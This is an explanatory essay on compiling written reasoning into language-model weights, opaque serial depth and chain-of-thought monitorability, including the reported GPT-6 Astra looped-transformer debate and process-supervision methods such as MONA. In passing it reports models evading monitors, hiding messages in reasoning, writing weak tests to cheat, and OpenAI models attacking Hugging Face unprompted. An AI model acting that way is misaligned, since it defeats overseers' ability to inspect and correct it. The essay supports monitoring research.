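After t training steps, the number of tokens removed is s(t) = ⌊Δt/T⌋, where T is the number of steps in one pass through the data and the brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues set Δ to 8, so each pass removes eight more tokens. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens of working, so removing them all takes about 31 passes.

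Each removal of tokens suddenly changes the task, and accuracy can collapse. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues followed every removal by resetting the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses past updates to set the size of new ones. About 2% of the time they also removed a few extra tokens early, to give the model some practice at the next stage. Even so, of two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, one learned nine-digit multiplication and the other failed.

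In the successful run, GPT-2 Small got 99% of the products right without writing any steps. The model has only 12 layers and about 117 million weights. When Deng and colleagues trained it on the answers alone from the start, it got none right.

In the final stage, s = m, so every written step is gone and the loss is −log P_θ(y | x), the ordinary loss on answers alone. Both versions of GPT-2 Small therefore finished training on the same objective, but only one learned to multiply. What a network learns depends on its earlier training as well as on the final loss. This suggests that compiling can preserve something of the steps even when the final objective ignores them.

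The network may no longer compute 48 and 360 on the way to 408, because training rewarded it for predicting whatever text remained at each stage, regardless of the internal method it used. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models lose the interpretable steps and suggest that probes might recover some of them. Researchers have since reverse-engineered a multiplication model of this kind to see which partial results it computes.

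On GSM8K, the benefit of internalising steps varied a lot between models. Mistral 7B got 51% right with internalised steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Phi-3 3.8B got only 31% right with internalised steps, compared with 28% after training on answers alone and 74% with written steps.

Developers can also remove only part of the written working. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do eleven-digit multiplication without any written steps, but it still got more than 70% of answers right with some of them removed. Because training removes tokens from the beginning, the reader sees the later steps of a calculation without the earlier ones they depend on.

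### Steps as internal states

Some methods keep intermediate steps but store them as numbers instead of words. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early attempt. A teacher model writes out its reasoning, and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's hidden states (its internal lists of numbers) directly from the question. Deng and colleagues report that with GPT-2 Small, the method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication.

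Later methods let the model take several internal steps in a row. Normally a model turns its last hidden state into a word and reads that word as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced COCONUT, which skips the word and feeds the hidden state, called a continuous thought, straight back in. Like stepwise internalisation, COCONUT starts with written reasoning and replaces the steps in order, starting with the first, in this case with one or two continuous thoughts per step.

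The training loss covers only the text that remains. Hao and colleagues stress that it encourages a continuous thought to help predict what comes after, not to compress the sentence the thought replaces. A thought that replaces "48" can hold anything useful for the rest of the problem.

A latent thought can hold something very different from a written step. On logic puzzles about made-up categories, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after one or two latent thoughts and looked at the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. After one thought, the category "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33, and several others were still candidates. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a branch that doesn't go through "lempus". A written chain would have had to name one category and continue from it, but the model seems to have kept several options open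 and dropped the weaker ones later.

COCONUT is therefore a good example of a compiled model that doesn't follow the procedure it learned from, but its parallel search explains little of its success. On these puzzles, COCONUT scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%. A version with the same gradual training but no continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, so most of the gain came from the schedule for removing text. Continuous thoughts mattered more on GSM8K, where COCONUT scored 34.1% and the version without them scored 21.6%. Without the gradual schedule, COCONUT scored only 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model trained on answers alone.

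Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the gradual schedule with a direct comparison between two ways of running the same model. In one run it learns to write out a full solution. In the other it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The loss has three parts:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD.

L_teacher is the loss on the written solution and its answer, L_student is the loss on the answer after the continuous thoughts, and α, β and γ set the relative weights of the three losses. L_KD compares the hidden states of the two runs in every layer, but only at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the run with written steps has processed the whole solution, and the other run has to reach a similar state through its six continuous thoughts.

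CODI trains the student to match the teacher's internal state at the colon before the answer, without specifying the steps that lead there. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this comparison as encouraging the internal steps to inherit the teacher's step-by-step structure. Any inheritance is indirect, because no part of the loss compares an individual thought with an individual written step. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds supervision of that kind. Shen and colleagues also had to leave the last written step out of the training solutions, because the model could otherwise copy the result from that step, and its state at the colon might then reflect very little of the earlier reasoning.

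Three of these papers tested GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 on GSM8K, which allows a rough comparison. Their set-ups differ slightly, hence the ranges.

| Training method | What the loss compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | the answer | 13–19% |
| Stepwise internalisation | the answer and any written steps that remain | 30% |
| COCONUT | the same, with internal states in place of removed steps | 34% |
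| CODI | the answer, a written solution, and the state just before the answer | 44% |
| Written chain of thought | every step and the answer | 41–44% |

The best compiled model performs as well as the one that writes its steps, but it does so by learning from written steps during training. A developer who wants a capable compiled model therefore has a reason to produce good traces, even if nobody will see any when the model runs. CODI's network also learns to write full solutions, so a user could ask it for one, but it would produce that solution in a separate run with its own computation.

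Reasoning may be harder to compile into larger models this way. With a Llama model of about one billion weights, CODI got 55.6% of answers right, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning. Stepwise internalisation got 19.0%, worse than the 30.9% from training on answers alone. All these systems are tiny by current standards, and the problems rarely need more than a few steps.

### Training on the written reasoning

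A developer can keep the reasoning steps visible by training the student on the teacher's whole trace. The loss then includes the reasoning text, so the student learns to write similar reasoning before it answers, though it may be smaller and cheaper to run than its teacher.

Distilling a search procedure can shorten the written reasoning without eliminating it. Deng and colleagues describe Searchformer, a model that first learned to imitate the written record of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and then trained on shorter records sampled from its own output. It still wrote down its steps but needed fewer of them than A*.

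Keeping the written reasoning can reduce accuracy. In the judging experiment with Llama-2-70B-chat, the researchers also trained a version to write out its evaluation before the verdict. It agreed with human judges less often than the verdict-only version in seven of the eight subject areas tested. The average gap was about three percentage points, a modest loss in exchange for a readable evaluation, provided that the evaluation really determines the verdict.

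*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) compared training with and without written reasoning on longer tasks. The students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which already wrote a chain of thought by default, and the teacher was the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. In AppWorld, a simulated environment where an AI agent operates everyday apps for a user, the researchers trained some students on the teacher's reasoning and actions and others on its actions alone.

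For the second group, each training example contained an empty reasoning block followed by an action. The empty block didn't count towards the loss, so the students never learned to leave it empty. The researchers also mixed in some of each student's earlier writing on unrelated topics and penalised any drift from how the original model would have continued it.

With reasoning switched on, the students filled their reasoning blocks again. The smaller student's success rate rose from 7.3% to 17.9%, and the larger one's from 11.5% to 25.4%. The smaller student also kept its way of writing. In the first two turns of each task, it opened every reasoning block with "Okay", as it had before training. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning began 85% of these blocks with "The user", as its teacher usually did, and its median reasoning length fell from 541 tokens to 70, close to the teacher's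 66.

Training on outputs alone therefore doesn't necessarily destroy a model's ability to reason in writing. The visible reasoning disappears if the developer chooses to train or run the model to answer without it. This weakens the claim that a compiled model can't expose any reasoning, at least for models that already reason in words. X in the 2018 experiments did not reason in words.

It is less clear whether the restored text is worth reading. The student learned its actions from examples that contained no reasoning, so its new text can't be a copy of the teacher's reasons. The student might use the text to choose its next action, or to rationalise an action that its new weights already make likely. Kopiczko and colleagues say the student uses its own reasoning to carry out what it has learned, but they evaluated every student with reasoning switched on, so they had no comparison to show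 how much the text contributes.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can learn from written reasons without repeating them. They placed a short summary of the teacher's reasoning between the empty block and the action, and trained the student on both. The smaller student's success rate rose to 34.5%, compared with 29.2% with the teacher's full reasoning, yet it never wrote a summary in its test runs. Summaries that the teacher invented afterwards, using only the action and its context, still raised the success rate to 29.0%. These plausible explanations provided about two thirds of the benefit of the real ones, so a student's success is weak evidence that the reasons in its training data were the true ones.

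Training a model with an empty reasoning block can also teach it bad habits. Kopiczko and colleagues cite work by Chua and others, who switched off a model's reasoning and trained it on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour. The model began to misbehave much more broadly, and it continued to do so after they switched its reasoning back on.

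## How much reasoning fits in a single pass

A network's fixed number of layers limits how much deliberation can be compiled into its weights. A slow process can take as many steps as a question needs, but a compiled model that writes no intermediate steps has to get from question to answer in one pass through its layers. Some questions need a long chain of steps, each using the result of the one before. If the chain is too long for the layers and there is no shorter way to the answer, training cannot make the compiled model reliable on those questions.

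The same limit is the main reason to expect that written reasoning will stay useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that models have to think out loud on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves up from layer to layer and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer again only if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass takes as input. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

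If this argument is right, compiling can hide only as much reasoning as a model can do between two tokens, and any longer reasoning must still be written out. How reassuring this is depends on how much the model can do in that single pass.

### Measuring depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into something a developer can calculate. They used circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, instead of counting layers, because people disagree about what counts as a layer and some kinds do more computation than others.

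A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, and connects them with wires. Some gates combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. Others apply a simple function to one number, such as setting negative values to zero. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth is roughly the time the calculation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only a depth of three, because the first step adds the numbers in four pairs, the second adds the four sums in two pairs, and the third adds the remaining two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

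Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply the input by a weight (1), set negatives to zero (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four products (2), set negatives to zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
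| Total | | 9 |

Nine is an upper bound, since a cleverer circuit might compute the same function in fewer levels. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that does the job:

Depth(f_θ) = min_C max_P Length(P).

Here f_θ is the function the network computes with weights θ, C is any circuit of permitted size that computes the same function, and P is a path through C. Finding the minimum is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds.

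Opaque serial depth applies this measure between the points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the input and output tokens. For each readable point u, let f_θᵘ be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. Then

opaque serial depth = max_u Depth(f_θᵘ).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The whole computation can be 1,000 passes deep, but the opaque serial depth is only one pass, because the model writes a token after every pass. If a developer compiles this reasoning into the weights and the model answers in one token, the opaque serial depth is still one pass, but the total depth also falls to one pass.

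For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds depend slightly on T, the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the longest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 levels to the largest model. Most of the levels come from adding up long lists of numbers, so a bound of 11,662 doesn't mean the model can take 11,662 steps that a person would call reasoning.

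The number of weights can be an even worse guide to depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that estimates depth from a model's code in seconds, at the price of overestimating it by about 28%. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. This model had 91 billion weights in total, yet its estimated depth was less than half that of Gemma 3 12B. (It had only 28 layers, and the estimate was for a short text, so the design itself may account for only part of the difference.)

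### Why the circuit needs a size limit

A circuit of unlimited size could use a lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible input. The circuit would find the right row through a series of yes-or-no choices, roughly one for each bit of the input. A permutation of 64 items takes 384 bits to write down, six for each item, so a table could give the result of applying the permutation a trillion times in a few hundred levels. The same is true of any other process that starts from this input, however long it takes.

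But the table would need a row for each of about 10⁸⁹ permutations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. X, with about 28 million weights, could store only a tiny fraction of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by allowing only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. They concede that this rule might still allow other artificial circuits, and suggest that people who use the measure for real decisions consider only circuits that experts find reasonable.

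### A shortcut through the permutation

The permutation example has a shortcut that needs no giant table. Following item 5 through 64 applications takes 64 lookups in a row, because each lookup gives the item to look up next. If 5 goes to 12, the next lookup is where 12 goes. H's halving method doesn't change this. H can't ask where 41 goes until it has the answer 41, so the 64 lookups at the bottom of the fully expanded tree still have to happen in order.

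Repeated doubling removes the wait. The network first works out where every item goes after two applications. It combines this table with itself to get a table for four applications, then eight, and so on. For item 5, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Applications | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 → 12 → 60, using single applications | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 → 60 → 28, using jumps of 2 | 28 |
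| 3 | 8 | 5 → 28 → 50, using jumps of 4 | 50 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 → 50 → 9, using jumps of 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 → 9 → 41, using jumps of 16 | 41 |
| 6 | 64 | 5 → 41 → 17, using jumps of 32 | 17 |

With the gates described above, a lookup among 64 items takes eight levels: one to test which item it is, one to multiply each test result by the matching entry, and six to add up the 64 products. The step-by-step method therefore needs 64 × 8 = 512 levels, and doubling needs 6 × 8 = 48. Doubling does more total work, 384 lookups instead of 64, because it looks up all 64 items in each of the six rounds. But the lookups within a round can run in parallel, and networks are good at parallel work.

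A fully expanded version of H's tree would contain every number in item 5's table, but not the rest of the calculation. By round six, the network has the destination of all 64 items after 32 applications, including dozens irrelevant to the question, and no trace contains such a table.

If a layer can do about one round of lookups, X's nine layers are enough for doubling but not for 64 lookups in a row. A version of X that answered reliably would then need a shortcut, such as doubling or counting around the loop.

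### Problems without a known shortcut

Doubling works because an item can be in only 64 places. The network can work out in advance what a block of steps does from each starting place, and then join the blocks together. If the state of a process consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to list in a table.

Complexity theorists believe that, for certain problems, a process like that has no other shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. The planner needs the best action for every situation, which depends on the situations that may follow, and on the ones after those. An ordinary computer can solve such problems in a reasonable number of steps. But if some widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of low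 depth and reasonable size can solve them all. A network that has to plan far ahead in a single pass would then have to rely on rules of thumb.

This is the best theoretical support for the view that hard tasks require a model to reason in text, but a developer can't use it to determine which tasks' reasoning can't be compiled into the weights. The conjectures concern how the required depth grows as problems get larger. A particular transit plan has a fixed size, and a big enough network might handle it in one pass.

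The compiled models in the experiments also failed on problems too small for depth to explain the failure. There are multiplication circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits, yet GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to multiply eleven-digit numbers without written steps. In practice, the limit was what training could find within the available layers, and better training can raise that limit without adding layers.

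Even when a task forces a model to reason in text, a person may not be able to understand that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide a computation inside ordinary-looking sentences so well that no monitor would detect it. In stress tests so far, however, models have struggled to evade a monitor while doing tasks that they could do well only with written reasoning. It is easier for a model to leave something out of its written reasoning, as the thyroid diagnoses showed.

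### A stricter measure that ignores training

The definition of opaque serial depth leaves people to decide what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter rule. A token counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce it in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of mostly human-made material.
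- Later training hasn't added new symbols without a human meaning.
- Nobody has retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else, such as another network's activations.

They also replace the polynomial size limit with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, each of which turns two 32-bit values into one. They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

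For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of D numbers per token and a text of T tokens, it comes to roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width raises it only to 5,160, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. Developers have mostly got longer reasoning out of their models by having them write more.

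Sheffield and colleagues designed NLS depth so that a developer could determine it before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. Ordinary distillation, prompting and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards) therefore leave it unchanged. They conclude the same about stepwise internalisation, because it adds no layers to the pass and no new symbols to the output.

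GPT-2 Small therefore had the same NLS depth when it wrote out its multiplications as when it wrote only the answers. This is correct, because the limit on how much reasoning fits in a single pass didn't change. But a developer can't use NLS depth to measure how much reasoning has moved from the written text into the weights. Garbled reasoning doesn't change the depth either, provided it became garbled in the normal course of training.

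Distillation can also pass on skills that the student would not have developed by itself. For example, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a teacher with very deep hidden computation might teach a shallower student to conceal messages in its chain of thought. They suggest that developers disclose when they distil from such teachers, since the student's own NLS depth wouldn't reveal it.

### What models do without writing

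A more direct test is to make a model answer immediately and see which problems it still gets right. The results indicate how much of the reasoning possible in a single pass the model has learned to do.

The evidence in late 2025 was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied a family of models whose pretraining computation differed up to a hundredfold, and which all received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. Among models of similar ability, a small one that wrote a lot was generally easier to monitor than a large one that wrote little, probably because a larger model does more computation per token and so can do more of its thinking without writing it out. A developer could choose the small model and pay for the extra writing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Reinforcement learning did little harm to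 monitorability in the two large training runs the researchers examined. They trained each model in the family only once, and one of the middle sizes didn't fit the trend.

In OpenAI's next large study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic. They examined two abilities that should make monitoring harder. The first is reasoning without a chain of thought, and the second is controllability, a model's ability to deliberately shape its written reasoning, which it would need to keep something out of that reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that chains of thought will become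 harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had presented low controllability as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026). The November result makes that reassurance look temporary and also matters for distillation, which trains on model-generated data almost by definition.

Pachocki and colleagues measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

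perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(next token)).

The sum runs over the N tokens of a text, and P is the probability the model gave each actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Lower perplexity may go with more reasoning in a single pass because people often work something out slowly and write down only the conclusion. To predict the "408" in "17 × 24 = 408", a network has to multiply within one pass, and to predict an expert's verdict, it helps to weigh the evidence internally as the expert did. Ordinary pretraining therefore compiles some deliberation into the weights without a separate distillation step.

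The evidence for the connection comes from comparing models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected results in which models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning reasoned better without a chain of thought afterwards. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, data and architecture, so a correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction. draganover wants every leading developer to publish its perplexity figures alongside the length of task its models can do without written reasoning.

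If the connection holds, relying on written steps became riskier in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for all developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the figures for models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February on, about seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year, and the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of writing because the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

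Outside testers also see models getting harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release and tracks the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In May the institute had warned only that they were likely to weaken. The finding covers more than reasoning in a single pass, because the institute counts a system as monitorable if observers can tell what it is doing from any available evidence, including its actions.

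### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Compiling uses the layers that a model already has. A developer can also raise the limit on how much reasoning fits in a single pass by giving the model more internal steps. One way is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which the data goes through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Running the whole pass k times multiplies the opaque serial depth by k without adding weights. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so a looped model isn't necessarily unusually deep, but a developer can easily add more loops.

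In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the strong reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the decision "potentially reckless" and pointed out that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July without human direction, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to find out what had happened. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other developers copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning.

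TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research, raised a different concern when he wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". TNW had also reported at launch that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

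Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki added that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes.

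The figure is good evidence against the fear that Astra carries out very long chains of hidden reasoning. It is weaker evidence against Greenblatt's argument, because a model can get much better at mathematics "in its head" without extra depth, by making better use of its layers. Pachocki's remark about architecture implies the same. A factor of two is also not negligible. Sheffield and colleagues, several of whom work at Redwood, think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. They add that even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

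Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, doubts that looping contributed to Astra's shorter reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), which the Chinese site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) translated and summarised, he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's previous generation, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. This is a reasonable explanation for shorter traces, but OpenAI acknowledges that Astra also became harder to monitor when it was trying to evade oversight, which Raschka's argument doesn't explain. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but they also say the cause is unclear.

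Compiling and adding internal steps can both remove reasoning from view, but only added steps change the depth.

| Change | Opaque serial depth | What happens to the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling steps into the weights | stays the same | training removes some or all of them |
| Looping the layers k times | up to k times as large | the model can still write them |
| Feeding hidden states back in, as COCONUT does | multiplied by the number of hidden steps | hidden states replace them |
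| Adding memory that only the model can read | no fixed limit | the model can still write them, but may rely on what it stored |

A developer can also combine the two by compiling a slow process into a model that loops. How much more reasoning would fit depends on whether the task has a shortcut. If the network has to follow the process step by step, doubling the depth doubles the number of steps it can take. The permutation task has a shortcut, and each extra round doubles the number of applications the network can cover, so going from six rounds to twelve would increase the total from 64 applications to 4,096.

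## Whether supervising the process restores visibility

If nobody can read a compiled model's reasoning, a developer might at least try to train it to reason well. Outcome-based supervision evaluates a system's final result, while process-based supervision evaluates its steps and can be used even when nobody can check the result. To train a model on the outcomes of its transit advice, a developer would have to build some of the lines and wait years to count passengers. Reviewers using process-based supervision could immediately check whether a comparison included running costs and counted the disruption only once. This approach suits the kind of task that iterated amplification is meant for.

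People use "supervising the process" for three practices. Reviewers can judge the steps of the slow process that produces the training data, or the steps that the deployed model writes. A developer can also constrain the network's activations to follow a chosen procedure.

### Checking the steps behind the training data

Suppose reviewers read every transcript used to produce X's training data and throw out any with a bad step. One transcript takes item 5 to 41 and then to 17. A careless one takes it to 31 and then to 17, making two mistakes that cancel. The reviewers reject the careless one, but either transcript would have given X the same question about 64 applications and the same answer, 17. Reviewing the transcripts can therefore change X only by changing which questions and answers it trains on, and cannot by itself determine how X gets from a question to its answer.

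In an early comparison of the two kinds of supervision, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, and needed less labelling. But to get the working right, the researchers needed either labels for individual steps or a reward model (a network that scores solutions) that had learned to imitate such labels. Their best methods cut wrong final answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and cut the share of solutions with faulty working, among those with a correct final answer, from 14.0% to 3.4%.

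A model compiled from these solutions would benefit from the extra correct answers, but not from the better working behind answers that were already correct, because compiling removes the working. On problems like these, a developer who trains on answers alone loses the main advantage of process-based supervision.

Checking the steps is still worthwhile if there is no answer key. For the transit comparison, it may be the only way to keep bad advice out of the training data.

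### Judging the steps a model writes

Step-by-step checking can also improve the answers themselves. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. A reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution:

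score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18. The researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to select one. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% using the most common answer.

The labellers judged whether a step was correct, not whether the model had used it, so a correct rationalisation would get full marks. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to score well, so the experiment couldn't test whether such training would distort the text.

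Checking steps one at a time can also miss a bad plan. Imagine a coding agent that first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. It can make its second task easier by writing weak tests, and a reviewer may see nothing wrong with any single test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues addressed this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on everything that follows from it. With rewards r at each step, and ignoring any discount for delay, the two training targets for step t are

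ordinary: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Under MONA, the reward for passing the tests never reaches the step that wrote them, so writing weak tests pays only if the overseer approves of them. In the researchers' test settings, ordinary training led to multi-step cheating that MONA largely prevented. The disadvantage is that the model can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see why it is good.

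MONA doesn't help much with a compiled model that answers in one step, because the overseer has only that step to approve, and approving it amounts to judging the answer.

A developer can instead keep the decomposition when the system is in use. Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, tried this in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). Developers wrote programs that answered questions about scientific papers through a series of smaller language model calls. When an answer was wrong, they read the record of these calls to find the one that had failed, then improved it, for instance by splitting it further.

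| Task | Less decomposed program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a clinical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judge how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains came with much weaker language models than today's, which may not need so much help. But the developers could also use the record to see which step to fix, which they couldn't do with only a compiled model's answer.

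A developer can keep the decomposition and still compile each part. In the 2018 system, H′ and X exchange readable messages even though each works in opaque passes. Those messages keep their meaning as long as each part is trained for its own role, but they can lose it if a developer later trains all the parts together on the final result. MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari games, has a component that predicts what will follow a move, but this isn't necessarily a readable model of the game. Training only requires its internal states to help predict rewards and choose good moves, so they need not correspond to positions on a board.

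### Constraining the steps inside the network

Li and colleagues' two conditions for a faithful step, internal encoding and causal influence on the output, also make sense as training targets.

SIM-CoT trains for encoding. It builds on methods such as COCONUT, which reason in hidden states. During training, a separate decoder receives each hidden state and has to write out the reasoning step that belongs to it. In outline, the loss is

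L = L_answer − λ Σₖ log P_φ(stepₖ | hₖ),

where hₖ is the k-th hidden state, φ stands for the decoder's weights and λ sets how much the steps count. For 12 × 34, the decoder might have to produce "12 × 4 = 48" from the first hidden state. Its errors also adjust the main model, which learns to store the 48 there. After training, the developer can remove the decoder, so it doesn't slow the model down.

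SIM-CoT was originally meant to make training more stable. When earlier methods used too many hidden states, the states tended to become nearly identical and accuracy collapsed. With GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised COCONUT's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and did 2.1 points better than written reasoning. These gains don't measure how well the decoder would serve a monitor, because a model might store the 48 for the decoder and work out 408 some other way.

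Interchange intervention training deals with the causal condition. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). The developer first writes a causal model, a small diagram of which intermediate values determine which others. For the permutation task, it could be "find the item at the halfway point, then apply the second half". The developer then picks a group of activations to hold the halfway item.

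Training runs the network on two questions and copies those activations from one run into the other. The network has to give the answer that the causal model would give after the same swap.

| Run | Halfway item | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Item 5, 64 applications | 41 | 17 |
| Item 5, 32 applications | 9 | 41 |
| Item 5, 64 applications, with the halfway item copied from the second run | 9 | 28 |

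The output in the last row answers neither of the original questions. To produce it reliably, the network must store the halfway item in the chosen activations and continue from there. A network that counts nine places around item 5's loop has no halfway item and would fail this test. The repeated-doubling method would pass, because its last round also goes from 5 to 41 to 17. The swaps therefore rule out some procedures but don't identify which of the remaining ones the network uses.

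If the network gives the right output for every possible swap, the causal model is a correct simplified description of what it does. In practice, training covers only a sample of swaps and leaves some errors. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a visual puzzle made of handwritten digits, on navigation instructions and on logical inference between sentences. It did better than using the same causal model to create extra prediction tasks or additional training data, and the networks it produced followed the causal model more closely.

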